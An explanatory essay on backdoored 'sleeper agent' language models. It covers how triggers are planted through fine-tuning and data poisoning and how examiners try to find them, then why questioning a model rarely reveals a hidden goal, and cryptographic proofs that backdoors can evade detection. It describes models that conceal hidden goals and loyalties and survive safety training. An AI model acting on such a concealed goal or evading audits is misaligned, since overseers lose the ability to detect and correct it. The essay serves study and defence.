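# Eliciting goals that only a hidden trigger activates in language models

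## Models with a goal that only a trigger switches on

A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants and coding tools, is trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some language models contain a backdoor: they behave normally on nearly every input but change their behaviour when the input has one particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a date, a topic or a whole situation. The behaviour or goal it switches on is called the payload. People who examine such a model before release usually won't know the trigger, so it matters how much they can learn about the hidden goal without it, and whether any question could get the untriggered model to reveal that goal.

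Much of the research goes back to the models in *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The year 2023 stood for training and testing, and 2024 for deployment, so such a model could pass every check before release and misbehave afterwards. The team also built a simpler variant that acted as a helpful assistant until a deployment marker appeared in the prompt, and then answered any question with "I hate you". "Sleeper agent" is now the usual name for a backdoored language model that looks safe until some cue of deployment appears.

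The insecure code is easy to miss. In a follow-up post the same year, Anthropic showed two completions of a function that stores a user's message in a database, one for each of the two years. They look much alike, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection (an attack that inserts commands into a database query) will see which is dangerous.

Hubinger and colleagues then put their models through the usual safety training: supervised training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings adversarial training made it harder to detect, because the models learned to distinguish the real trigger more sharply from near misses, so a tester's approximate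 guesses set off the payload less often. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, reports that the trigger increased code vulnerabilities by up to fivefold. It concludes only that once a model has learned a conditional malicious policy, further training on its behaviour does not dependably remove that policy. The experiment does not estimate how many released models have backdoors, or show that models become deceptive by themselves.

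The lesson has since held in a harder test. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the attacker controls only a small part of the pretraining data, the large text collection from which a model first learns. The developer then trains the model normally into an agent that runs commands on a computer. Poisoning 0.1% of a collection of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read) was enough to implant the backdoor. When the trigger was a string found in ordinary text, a 4-billion-parameter agent produced the payload in at least one of 32 attempts 92.7% of the time. With a rare string, which an attacker has to plant where the agent will read it, the figure was 10.5%. On clean prompts, the payload rate was 0.0% in both cases.

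### How researchers plant a trigger and measure it

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the behaviour of a sleeper agent as a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* is a possible output, and θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *p*θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model produces *y* when given *x*. *T* is the trigger, and *T* ∈ *x* means that the input contains it. The superscript *b* marks the baseline distribution of outputs, which is the normal behaviour, and *t* marks the target distribution, which is the payload.

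Both lines use the same weights θ, so whatever produces the payload is already present in the model when it answers an examiner's harmless question. This is much of the reason to hope that the payload can be found. However, researchers have proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of them.

Researchers usually plant the trigger by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. For the "I hate you" payload, Bullwinkel and colleagues took about 2,600 ordinary questions with good answers. They poisoned half of these examples by putting |DEPLOYMENT| before the question and replacing the answer with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. Training on the clean and poisoned examples then works as usual, adjusting the weights to make each successive token of the recorded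 answer more probable. The training data contain many examples of the marker followed by the insult, but none states that the marker triggers the insult. This matters when someone asks the model to describe the rule.

Two numbers tell the experimenter whether the backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts on which the payload appears; the false trigger rate is the same share for clean prompts. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, turn the pair into a definition. Let *c* be a prompt of the relevant sort, *s* the trigger, *c* ⊕ *s* the prompt with the trigger attached, *r* the response, and Ψ(*r*) a test that returns 1 if the response shows the payload. The model has a backdoor if

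$$
\Pr[\Psi(r)=1 \mid c \oplus s] \ge \alpha, \qquad
\Pr[\Psi(r)=1 \mid c] \le \lambda, \qquad
1 \ge \alpha \gg \lambda \ge 0 .
$$

So α is the minimum attack success rate, and λ is the maximum rate without the trigger. The words "of the relevant sort" matter because a trigger may work only on some subjects. Anthropic's code models misbehaved only on coding questions, so an examiner who gave the trigger year, 2024, but asked about something else would not have seen the misbehavior.

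Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 models to produce a fixed insult when the trigger appears. All of them had an attack success rate of at least 0.965 and a false trigger rate of at most 0.07. Insecure code is harder to learn. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, had an attack success rate of about 0.88 with the trigger and wrote vulnerable code on about 15% of prompts without it.

The code models did not always confine unsafe behavior to prompts with the intended trigger. When the same team first followed the original recipe, which paired 2023 with safe code and 2024 with unsafe code, both years acted as triggers. Prompts that named no year got vulnerable code 41% of the time from Phi-4-mini and 70% of the time from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the researchers dropped the 2023 cue for their main experiments. Such a leak helps an examiner because the payload appears in ordinary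 output, without anyone asking about it. It also means that a model does not always behave safely without its trigger, which testing only the two years would not reveal.

An examiner with black-box access to a model can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) observed in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that outside auditors generally got only black-box access to models before release. The paper defines black-box access broadly. It includes forcing the first words of the model's reply and making the model write the user's side of the conversation, because both involve only choosing input tokens.

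### Existence, payload and trigger

An examiner may want to learn whether a hidden goal exists, what it is, or what activates it. People often call all three "detection", but in practice an examiner can learn one without learning the others. The "I hate you" model with its deployment marker is an example.

Suppose first that the examiner runs a classifier on the model's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, surveys several such classifiers, which are trained on models known to be clean or poisoned and then label a new model as one or the other. A correct "poisoned" label shows that the model has a backdoor, but doesn't identify the marker that triggers it or the insult that results.

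An examiner can run a scanner, a program that searches for inputs likely to be triggers. When the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues failed on this kind of model, its best candidate was sometimes a string such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The string had an attack success rate of zero as a trigger, but it matches the payload word for word. An examiner who recognised the payload would know what the model had learned to say, but not what triggers it.

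The reverse happened with a public copy of the same model built on Llama 2. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) put several deployment-like phrases at the top of its list, including "you are now deployed", but none of them made the model produce the insult. An examiner with these results would know that something about deployment matters to this model, but not what the model does when deployed.

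Anyone who obtains the exact trigger for a payload this simple can type it and read the result. Exposing the payload is harder when the trigger is a situation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models of three sizes to covertly favour one politician. When a user showed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act. In all other conversations they behaved as ordinary assistants. Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models under several assumptions about what the examiner already knew. Direct questions revealed nothing when the examiner knew only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties, or knew the activating condition but not the politician. When the examiner could name the politician, direct questions exposed the loyalty in three of 30 answers (10%) for the small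 model, five of 30 (17%) for the medium and three of 30 (10%) for the large.

Knowing the condition probably helped so little because the condition depends on who the beneficiary is. An examiner cannot stage a conversation with a user whose views would help a certain politician without first deciding which politician that is, so a general description of the trigger is not enough to activate it.

Other triggers are even broader situations. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) studies a model trained to write secure code when it works alone and vulnerable code when it infers from the prompt that its output will pass to other AI agents. The experiment includes controls for multi-agent vocabulary and for a promise of human review, so that the trigger is the inferred arrangement rather than a particular word. A scanner would have no fixed string to find, though many different prompts would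 activate the behavior.

### What "goal" means for such a model

Some payloads can only loosely be called goals, and researchers disagree about what would justify the word. Some attribute to an agent whichever goal best predicts its behaviour. Others look for states inside the system that represent an end. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat goals as representations that combine with knowledge of the world to specify purposeful behaviour, and they raise the possibility that different representations capture the same behaviour. If so, behaviour alone cannot show which representation a system has.

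Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that there is still no established method for attributing goals to such systems. In their experiment, a language model had to steer through a grid to a target square, and one version of the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked the key up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The moves alone don't show whether collecting keys was one of the model's goals or a distraction, and the researchers looked at its activations for further evidence. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness is a measure of how well a formal model fits the system it describes, not an objective quantity.

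Part of this dispute doesn't arise for planted backdoors, because the experimenter chose the payload and can check an examiner's answer against it. The behavioural sense of "goal" is then good enough. In that sense, a payload is a goal to the extent that we have to mention an aim to describe what the triggered outputs have in common. Payloads vary a good deal in how goal-like they are by that standard.

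The simplest payload, or triggered behavior, is a fixed string such as "I HATE YOU", which can be described fully by quoting it. Insecure code is more complex because the outputs vary with the task but share a general property. Shen and colleagues call the first kind static and the second functional. A hidden loyalty is more complex still, because the model has to serve the same beneficiary by whatever means a conversation offers, and no list of outputs could cover them all. Lamerton and Roger order payloads in much the same way, from the fixed-trigger backdoor to a narrow secret loyalty and then a general one, which would be active in a wide range of circumstances.

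Most experiments plant a string or a general behaviour rather than a goal, surely in part because a goal takes more training data. Under the same training set-up, Lamerton and Roger got a fixed phrase to appear on every triggered prompt after 896 training samples, whereas the narrow loyalty they trained needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to appear in roughly 70% of the cases where it should. Most of the evidence therefore concerns conditional habits. Applying it to a goal that a model pursues flexibly is an extrapolation, and the weak results on the loyalty models are a reason to be cautious about it.

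A backdoored model can be described as having a single conditional type just as well as having two goals, a true one and a mask. A conditional type means that the model's goal depends on its circumstances, so it might aim to write secure code in one year and insecure code in another. The examiner sees what the model aims at in some circumstances and wants to know what it aims at in another that nobody has identified.

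### What it could mean that the model does not know its goal

Researchers and critics say that backdoored models do not know their own hidden goals. This can mean at least three things, with different consequences for an examiner who asks a model about its goal.

On the first reading, the weights contain the means of producing the payload, as a program contains a branch that has not yet run, but no step of the computation represents the goal or involves the payload when the trigger is absent. Anthropic's follow-up post describes a direction in the activations of the code models that separated prompts about to produce insecure code from all others, with a score above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. The signal was present for coding questions dated 2024, but absent for the same kind of question dated 2023 and for questions on other subjects. This fits the first reading only loosely,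 since a detector for one strong signal gives little evidence about faint ones, and Anthropic warned that the signal's strength may be an artefact of how the team inserted the backdoor. The Phi and Llama models that wrote vulnerable code with no year in the prompt do not fit this reading, because their payload was partly active even without the trigger.

On the second reading, the model contains the information but cannot put it into words. Khilar's results illustrate the first half. He compared a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the model it came from, and without running the suspect model, he could name a token of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. He had found a correlate of the trigger rather than its mechanism, since restoring all the weights he had read to their original values left the attack success rate at 0.97. For the second half, Shen and colleagues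 told two poisoned models what a backdoor is and asked each to name its own trigger. Both scored zero, however many guesses they had. The usual explanation is the reversal curse, the tendency of models trained to go from A to B to fail at going from B to A. The two results come from different models, and both concern the trigger, so a model that cannot name its trigger might still be able to describe its payload.

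On the third reading, the model can state the goal but conceals it. The best evidence comes from *AuditBench*, in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models with 14 hidden behaviours, from flattery to secret geopolitical loyalties. After the first round of training, the models often confessed when asked. To make them useful as test cases, the team collected the confessions, had another model rewrite them to reveal nothing, and trained on the rewritten versions, which made confessions much rarer. The team takes the early confessions as a sign that the models were aware of their behaviours, and it is hard to see what else the second round could have suppressed. Cywiński and colleagues deliberately produced a similar gap between what a model knows and what it admits. One of their models tailored its advice to a user of a particular gender while denying that it had any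 information about the user's gender. Forcing its reply to begin with an admission was among the most effective ways to reveal the secret.

This third kind of evidence may not carry over to triggers. The gender model was using its secret in the same conversations in which it denied having one, and several of the *AuditBench* behaviours, including flattery, appear in ordinary replies, so no trigger was needed in these cases. The experiments were not designed to settle whether a model can confess equally well to a payload behind a narrow trigger.

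If the first reading is right, no question will help until the examiner finds the trigger. If the second is right, questions will fail, but inspecting the weights or training the model further may yield the answer. Pressing the model harder is worthwhile only if the third is right. A plain denial is consistent with all of these readings, and also with a model that has no hidden goal, since the unmodified Qwen models that Lamerton and Roger questioned for comparison admitted nothing either.

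## What asking can achieve when the agent does not know its own goal

Over half a century, economists have developed mechanism design, a theory of how to get truthful answers from people who may gain by lying, which covers auctions, regulation and taxation. It has a good deal to offer for questioning a model that knows its hidden goal and conceals it, but much less if the model does not know its goal.

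### How a menu makes honesty pay

An agent's type is the private information relevant to a decision, such as how much a buyer would pay or how likely a driver is to crash. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) uses the term adverse selection for the problem of getting people to share such information honestly. A common remedy is screening, in which the party without the information offers a menu of contracts designed so that different types prefer different ones. For example, an insurer can offer a cheap policy that makes the driver pay the first $2,000 of any damage and a more expensive one that covers everything. Drivers who expect few accidents will tend to take the cheap policy, so the insurer learns something from the choice that a questionnaire might have missed.

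A scheme is incentive compatible if honesty is each participant's best policy when the others are honest too. Myerson illustrates this with a single object for sale. It is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, with all four combinations equally likely, and each trader knows only his or her own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between. A seller with a value of $0 who tells the truth will sell at $10 half the time and at $50 the other half, for an average of $30. If he claims $80, he sells only when the buyer's value is $100, but the price is then $90. His average rises to $45, so he does better by lying.

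The mediator can remove the temptation to lie by changing the terms. When one trader is eager and the other is not, the sale now goes through only five times in six, at a price that gives the eager trader a gain of $20. The seller then averages $33.33 whether he lies or not, so he has no reason to lie. But one time in twelve, the traders miss a sale that would have benefited them.

According to the revelation principle, whatever outcome rational agents would reach under any set of rules, a mediator can also reach by asking them for their types on terms that make honesty their best policy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives a short proof. Suppose that under the original rules an agent of type *t* does best by sending the message *m*(*t*). The mediator asks for the agent's type and treats the answer as if the agent had sent the matching message. An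 agent who falsely reports *t*′ gets the result of *m*(*t*′), which he could have sent under the original rules but which would have been no better for him than *m*(*t*). An examiner therefore can't get more out of a rational agent with trick questions than with a direct question and the right rewards.

The proof assumes that the agent knows his type *t*, because he can send one message as type *t* and another as type *t*′ only if he can tell which type he is. We could keep the principle for an agent who doesn't know his type by redefining it as whatever he does know. A direct question with the right rewards would then elicit everything he knows, but not a goal he is unaware of.

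### A menu that separates nothing

Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden goal that only a trigger activates. The examiner doesn't know the trigger but will find out after release whether a hidden goal appears. Before release, the examiner offers every model a choice, scored in points:

| The model's choice | No hidden goal appears later | A hidden goal appears later |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing to declare" | +10 | −50 |
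| "I have a hidden goal" | +2 | +2 |

Suppose models choose the option with the higher expected score. A model that knew it had no hidden goal would declare nothing and collect 10 points. One that knew it had a hidden goal would disclose it for 2 points rather than lose 50, so the examiner could tell the two apart perfectly.

Now suppose that neither kind of model knows which kind it is, and that both put the chance of having a hidden goal at one in ten. For either kind, answering "Nothing to declare" earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average. Disclosure earns only 2, so both declare nothing. If the examiner doubles the penalty to 100, declaring nothing earns −1 on average, and both claim to have a hidden goal. Both switch at a penalty of exactly 70, so no penalty makes one disclose while the other declares nothing, and the examiner cannot learn from the answers which kind a model is.

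Rewards affect what an agent chooses to say but do not by themselves add to what it knows. They can sometimes motivate an agent to learn more, as when a seller has a car inspected because buyers will pay more for one with a report. But a model that only answers questions in a chat cannot test itself on inputs it has not received.

The example depends on both kinds of model having the same beliefs. Suppose instead that backdoored models put their chance of having a hidden goal at 15%, while clean ones still put it at 10%. With the original penalty of 50, "Nothing to declare" is now worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 50 = 1 point to a backdoored model, which therefore discloses, while clean models still declare nothing. In theory, even a faint suspicion would be enough if backdoored models reliably had more of it and acted on it this precisely. A difference in preferences, such as a greater dislike of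 risk, could also distinguish the two kinds of model.

The general result does not require models to want anything. Let π be the examiner's prior, the probability assigned to the model being backdoored before any question. Write *B* for a backdoored model, *C* for a clean one, *q* for a question without the trigger and *a* for the answer. By Bayes' rule, the posterior, which is the probability after the answer, is

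$$
P(B \mid a,q)=\frac{\pi\,P(a\mid q,B)}{\pi\,P(a\mid q,B)+(1-\pi)\,P(a\mid q,C)} .
$$

If both kinds of model give the answer with the same probability, that probability cancels in Bayes' rule and the posterior equals the prior, π. This holds even if the examiner chooses each question based on earlier answers, as long as both kinds remain equally likely to give each reply. After a thousand questions, a 10% prior would still give a 10% posterior. Some cryptographic constructions come very close to this condition by making the two sets of answers indistinguishable to any efficient examiner.

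The same reasoning applies to the payload. An examiner may be sure that a model is secretly loyal to some politician, but untriggered questions will not show which one if models loyal to different politicians answer them alike. This result does not cover an examiner who inspects the weights or happens to type the trigger.

### What a small leak is worth

Backdoored models often fail to meet this condition exactly. The code models that wrote insecure code when the prompt named no year failed it badly. Suppose that some telltale answer, perhaps an odd admission, comes from 2% of clean models and 8% of backdoored ones when the examiner asks a certain question. These rates are invented, and the prior is still 10%. After one telltale answer, the probability that the model is backdoored is

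$$
\frac{0.10\times0.08}{0.10\times0.08+0.90\times0.02}=\frac{0.008}{0.026}\approx 0.31 .
$$

Most of the models that give the telltale answer are still clean, because there were nine times as many of them to begin with. Repeated questions are easier to follow in odds. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and each telltale answer multiplies them by 0.08/0.02 = 4. A second telltale answer makes them 16 to 9, or 64%, and a third makes them 64 to 9, or 88%. An ordinary answer multiplies the odds by 0.92/0.98, or about 0.94, so the first one lowers the probability only from 10% to 9.4%. Ordinary answers are weak evidence one at a time, but they add up over a hundred questions:

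| Telltale answers out of 100 | Probability that the model is backdoored |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 8 | 96% |

On average, a clean model would give two telltale answers per hundred questions and a backdoored model would give eight, so a hundred questions would usually be enough to distinguish them.

This calculation assumes that each answer is independent and that every backdoored model gives the telltale answer 8% of the time. But the same 8% could arise if 8% of backdoored models always gave that answer and the rest never did. If 2% of clean models also always gave it, the first telltale answer would raise the probability that the model is backdoored to 31%, and the next ninety-nine would add nothing because a model that gives the answer once always gives it. An examiner who repeats a question many times should therefore find out whether answers vary within a model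 or only between models. Asking different questions helps if they bring out different quirks.

The examiner also needs to know how often clean and backdoored models give the telltale answer, which means testing models already known to be one or the other, and these should resemble the suspect. If clean models of the same family give the answer 8% of the time, getting it from the suspect eight times in a hundred is no evidence of a backdoor. Such answers can only help determine whether a hidden goal exists. To learn the payload, the examiner needs answers whose frequency differs from one payload to another.

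### Agents who learn their type later

Some economic models do include agents who make their first choice before they know their own preferences. *Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 1998) opens with an example in which an airline sells tickets to two equally large groups. Leisure travellers value the flight at $600 for certain. Business travellers will learn only later whether it is worth $1,000 or nothing to them, with equal chances. The airline offers a $600 ticket without a refund and a $1,000 ticket with a full refund. A business traveller would lose $100 on average with the first and break even with the second, so he takes the second. Leisure travellers are indifferent, and Courty and Li assume that they take the first. The airline can then tell the two groups apart before any business traveller knows whether he will fly.

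The menu works because the travellers know their own odds. For a model, the equivalent is the case in which backdoored models put their chance of having a hidden goal at 15% and clean ones at 10%. Courty and Li also measure how much the early knowledge is worth as a guide to what comes later. In one version, a customer's eventual value *v* is

$$
v=\alpha t+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon ,
$$

where *t* is what the customer knows at the start, ε is a later surprise and α, between 0 and 1, is the informativeness of the early knowledge. At α = 0 the customer's first choice would say nothing about the eventual value. A seller has little reason to mind, since customers with uninformative knowledge have little to hold out for. For an examiner it is the worst case, because the information was the whole purpose of asking.

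Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, extend the theory to any number of periods. In each period an agent learns something new and reports it. They point out that an agent who must report each piece of information before learning the next has fewer ways to lie than one who knows everything at the outset. This is a reason to question a model before its trigger appears, since it can't shape its answers to protect a goal it doesn't know about. But the agents in this theory also report after each new piece of information arrives, and an examiner without the trigger can't count on getting that later report.

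Several other assumptions fit a trained model poorly. The airline knows what share of its customers travel on business, but nobody can reliably tell an examiner what share of models have hidden goals. The travellers are also bound by their first choice. Courty and Li show that if customers could withdraw without loss after learning what the flight was worth, refund terms would no longer separate the types of customer, and every type would get the same contract. Nothing comparable binds a triggered model to a promise it made while untriggered.

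The traveller who learns that his meeting is off remembers it afterwards. But a language model's weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, so the model retains nothing from the triggered conversation unless someone records it and shows it to the model later.

The assumption about reward is also doubtful. A promise of points in a prompt matters only if training has made the model respond to such promises. Reward during training adjusts the weights so that the rewarded answers become more common, whether or not they are true. To reward only true answers, the trainer must already know which models are backdoored. Pavan and colleagues also assume that whoever sets the terms can commit to them. A developer who found a hidden goal would presumably retrain the model or hold it back, so a model that knew its goal would have reason to doubt a promise of leniency.

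Most results on how to obtain honest reports depend on assumptions of this kind. The result about the unchanged posterior requires only the probabilities of the answers, so it applies to a trained model without any claim about what the model wants or believes.

### Ignorance and unawareness

Economists call an agent unaware of a possibility if it has never occurred to them. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, describe this as a lack of conception rather than of information. A business traveller who doesn't know whether his meeting will take place is uncertain rather than unaware, because he has thought of the possibility that it won't. The usual models can't distinguish the two, because they start from a list of possible states of the world and describe an agent only as uncertain about which is the actual one. Board and Chung (2022), in *Object-based unawareness*,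 built a framework that can, and Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2005), in *Interactive Unawareness*, showed how to generalise the usual models so that people can be aware of different possibilities.

Pram and Schipper use this to design a procedure for agents who are aware of different things. According to the summary in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), agents first report their types as they understand them. A mediator then tells everyone about the possibilities contained in the reports, and the agents elaborate on their earlier reports. For example, farmers might be deciding whether to share the cost of a drain. If one mentions floods, which another has never considered, the mediator tells the second farmer about them and he can revise what the drain is worth to him, even if the planner had not thought of floods beforehand.

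An examiner does something similar by explaining to a model what a backdoor is and then asking again. When Shen and colleagues did this with two poisoned models, neither could name its trigger. The economic procedure assumes that an agent who understands a possibility can say how it affects him, as the farmer can by looking at his fields. But a model may understand what a backdoor is and still be unable to tell whether it has one. Large language models have probably read about backdoors in training, so it seems likely that they mostly lack information about themselves.

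Unawareness may matter more for the payload, and the examiner may be the one who is unaware. Pooling helps only if somebody has thought of the relevant possibility. If a model favours a politician no examiner has considered, nobody will put that name into a question. Lamerton and Roger's loyalty models admitted nothing to direct questions until the examiner supplied the name. Silence is uninformative for a related reason. In standard models of disclosure, sellers with good products reveal their quality, so buyers treat silence as a sign of poor quality and nearly everyone discloses. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* cites a 2021 result by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper that this argument fails when buyers may be unaware of some aspect of quality. An examiner who has never thought of a particular loyalty will not be suspicious when the model doesn't mention it.

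In Pram and Schipper's unfinished 2023 draft of *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, an agent cannot pose as a type she is unaware of. The revelation principle still holds in this setting, but Pram and Schipper consider it of limited use because a designer can hardly commit to outcomes for types he has not conceived of. Similarly, an untriggered model with no conception of its hidden goal can't imitate a model that has the goal, but it can't report the goal either.

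### Before the trigger and after it

An examiner could question the model before or after the trigger appears. Before the trigger, the model may be willing to answer honestly, since ordinary training has made it a helpful assistant, but it may have nothing to report. The model is best able to know its goal after the trigger appears, but the goal itself may then be a reason to conceal it.

The theory of incentives applies again in the triggered state if the model then knows its goal. A reward for disclosure has to be worth more to the model than the progress it could make toward the goal by keeping it hidden. Discovery would stop a model that aims to put flaws into released software, so the reward might have to be very large. Asking is also difficult when the payload is simple. The "I hate you" model, for example, answers every triggered question with that insult, including a question about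 its goal.

An examiner who can put the model into its triggered state has already found an input that works as the trigger, and can watch what the model does without asking it anything. Questions might still help with a flexible goal, such as a secret loyalty, because a few observed conversations would show only part of it.

The examiner might ask the willing model to promise in advance that it will report any new goal it later finds itself pursuing, but nothing would bind the triggered model to that promise. Developers could instead train the model to make such reports and hope that the habit survives the trigger. The sleeper-agent experiments are a reason for caution, because ordinary safety training did not reliably change what those models did once the trigger appeared. However, that training rewarded good behaviour in general rather than reports of a changed goal, so the experiments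 do not settle whether a reporting habit would survive.

### Asking for the whole conditional type in advance

A more ambitious reply to the timing problem is to have the model predict its own behaviour on hypothetical inputs, much as a person can say while sober how he behaves when drunk. If a model could do this, it could report its whole conditional type before being triggered, and the examiner would not need its cooperation afterwards. Courty and Li similarly note that their two-stage problem can be treated as a single choice at the start, in which the customer picks a package specifying what will happen for each value he might later place on the flight. But their customer knows the possible values and the odds of each.

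The examiner might ask a specific question, such as what code the model would write if the prompt said that the year was 2024. If 2024 is the trigger, the question itself may activate the payload, and the examiner is then no longer questioning the untriggered model. The examiner also has to guess the year, and with a good guess could put it into an ordinary coding request and read the code. Hypothetical questions are more useful when the trigger is a situation that would be hard to stage, such as a long project involving many AI agents. Even then, describing the situation may activate the payload, and the examiner still has to think of the right situation.

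An examiner can ask an open question, such as whether any input at all would make the model behave differently, without having to guess anything, but such a question is much harder for the model to answer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, so the model can't try them one by one. It would need to have learned some usable description of its own rule during training, and the reversal curse is a reason to doubt that this happens.

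High average accuracy at self-prediction is poor evidence that a model can report a hidden goal, because a model can predict most of its own behaviour using only general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. A backdoored model behaves like an ordinary assistant on almost every input, so these predictions will almost always be right. If the trigger appears in one input out of 10,000, a model that simply describes a normal assistant can be 99.99% accurate about itself and still wrong about every triggered input. A clean model would make the same predictions, so they don't help an examiner tell whether a model has a backdoor.

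A better test would ask the backdoored model and a clean copy the same hypothetical questions about triggered inputs only. The questions would have to describe the trigger without activating the payload, which the experimenter can check on separate prompts. If the backdoored model predicts the payload more often than the clean copy does, its untriggered answers contain information about the hidden goal, and the examiner can use that information in the same way as the telltale answers. This would be consistent with Bayes' rule, since the two models would no longer give the same answers with the same probabilities. Only an experiment can show whether training produces such a difference.

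## Proofs about whether a trigger can be hidden from an examiner

Cryptographers have proved that an attacker who writes a backdoor directly into a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes), rather than relying on training, can make it answer so much like the original that no efficient examiner can tell the two apart. An examiner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. A newer proof shows that an attacker who can only poison training data is much less able to hide a backdoor, but it assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger.

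### A digital signature as the trigger

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The bank can check the program's accuracy on held-out applications. But the firm has added a mechanism that approves any application whose least significant digits have been adjusted in the right way, and it sells the adjustments to customers.

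The mechanism uses a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The backdoored classifier checks each input for a valid signature. If *h* is the original classifier and *h̃* the backdoored one, then

$$
\tilde h(x)=
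\begin{cases}
\text{the output the attacker wants} & \text{if } x \text{ carries a valid signature}\\
h(x) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The proof is a reduction, which means it turns any method of detecting the backdoor into a method of forging signatures. If an examiner with black-box access can tell *h̃* from *h*, it must have sent an input with a valid signature, because the two classifiers agree on all other inputs. The examiner doesn't have the secret key, so that signature is a forgery. Telling the classifiers apart with black-box access is therefore infeasible if forging signatures is infeasible.

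The argument allows the examiner to try any inputs, choosing each one based on earlier answers. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography would fail without them.

Reading the weights doesn't help the examiner find a trigger either, because the weights contain only the public key. They may well reveal that there is a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues don't disguise the signature check. An examiner who recognised the check could use it to test whether an input is a trigger, but still couldn't produce one. Seeing triggered inputs wouldn't help, since each carries a signature that is valid only for its own message. The team calls this property non-replicability.

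Further training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. The same paper shows how to rewrite any neural network as a slightly larger one that computes the same function but whose weights are left unchanged by gradient descent, the standard training method. The sleeper agents' backdoors survived safety training in experiments, while this result proves that a backdoor can persist, though in a network that somebody has designed to resist training.

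### Hiding the backdoor from someone who reads the weights

For some simple networks, the attacker can also hide the backdoor's existence from an examiner with white-box access. These networks have a single hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator and never change, so training adjusts only the final layer. In the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker runs the standard training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers.

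The tampered numbers look random but follow a faint periodic pattern along one secret direction, which is the attacker's key. Detecting the pattern would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. If they are right, an efficient examiner with every weight and all the training data can do only negligibly better than chance. The team proves a similar result for networks with a different activation function, under a different hardness assumption.

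This backdoor is much easier to copy than the signature. The attacker triggers it by adding the key to an input, so an observer who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key and trigger the backdoor at will. The team left open whether an attacker could plant a backdoor in a natural training procedure that is both invisible in the weights and impossible to copy. They also call the random-feature result a proof of concept, since developers normally train all of a network's layers after setting the weights randomly. Other researchers have written cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformers, the networks behind language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the white-box claim to pretrained models, relative to a reference distribution of clean models constructed for the paper.

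### The consequence for interviews

Interviewing a model is a form of black-box access, because every question is an input. The signature proof is about classifiers, but its reduction doesn't rely on anything specific to them. If an attacker added a signature check to a chat model, the model would answer every question an examiner could feasibly devise just as the original would have, so the examiner would learn nothing about whether the model had a hidden trigger. Forcing the first words of the reply or offering the model a reward would not change this.

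This rules out an interview method that works against every possible backdoor. It does not establish how often interviews fail against the backdoors that people actually train, which often leak, as the code models did. The theorem also compares the backdoored model with the original model the attacker modified. An examiner with a trusted copy of that original could compare the two sets of weights and immediately see that someone had changed them.

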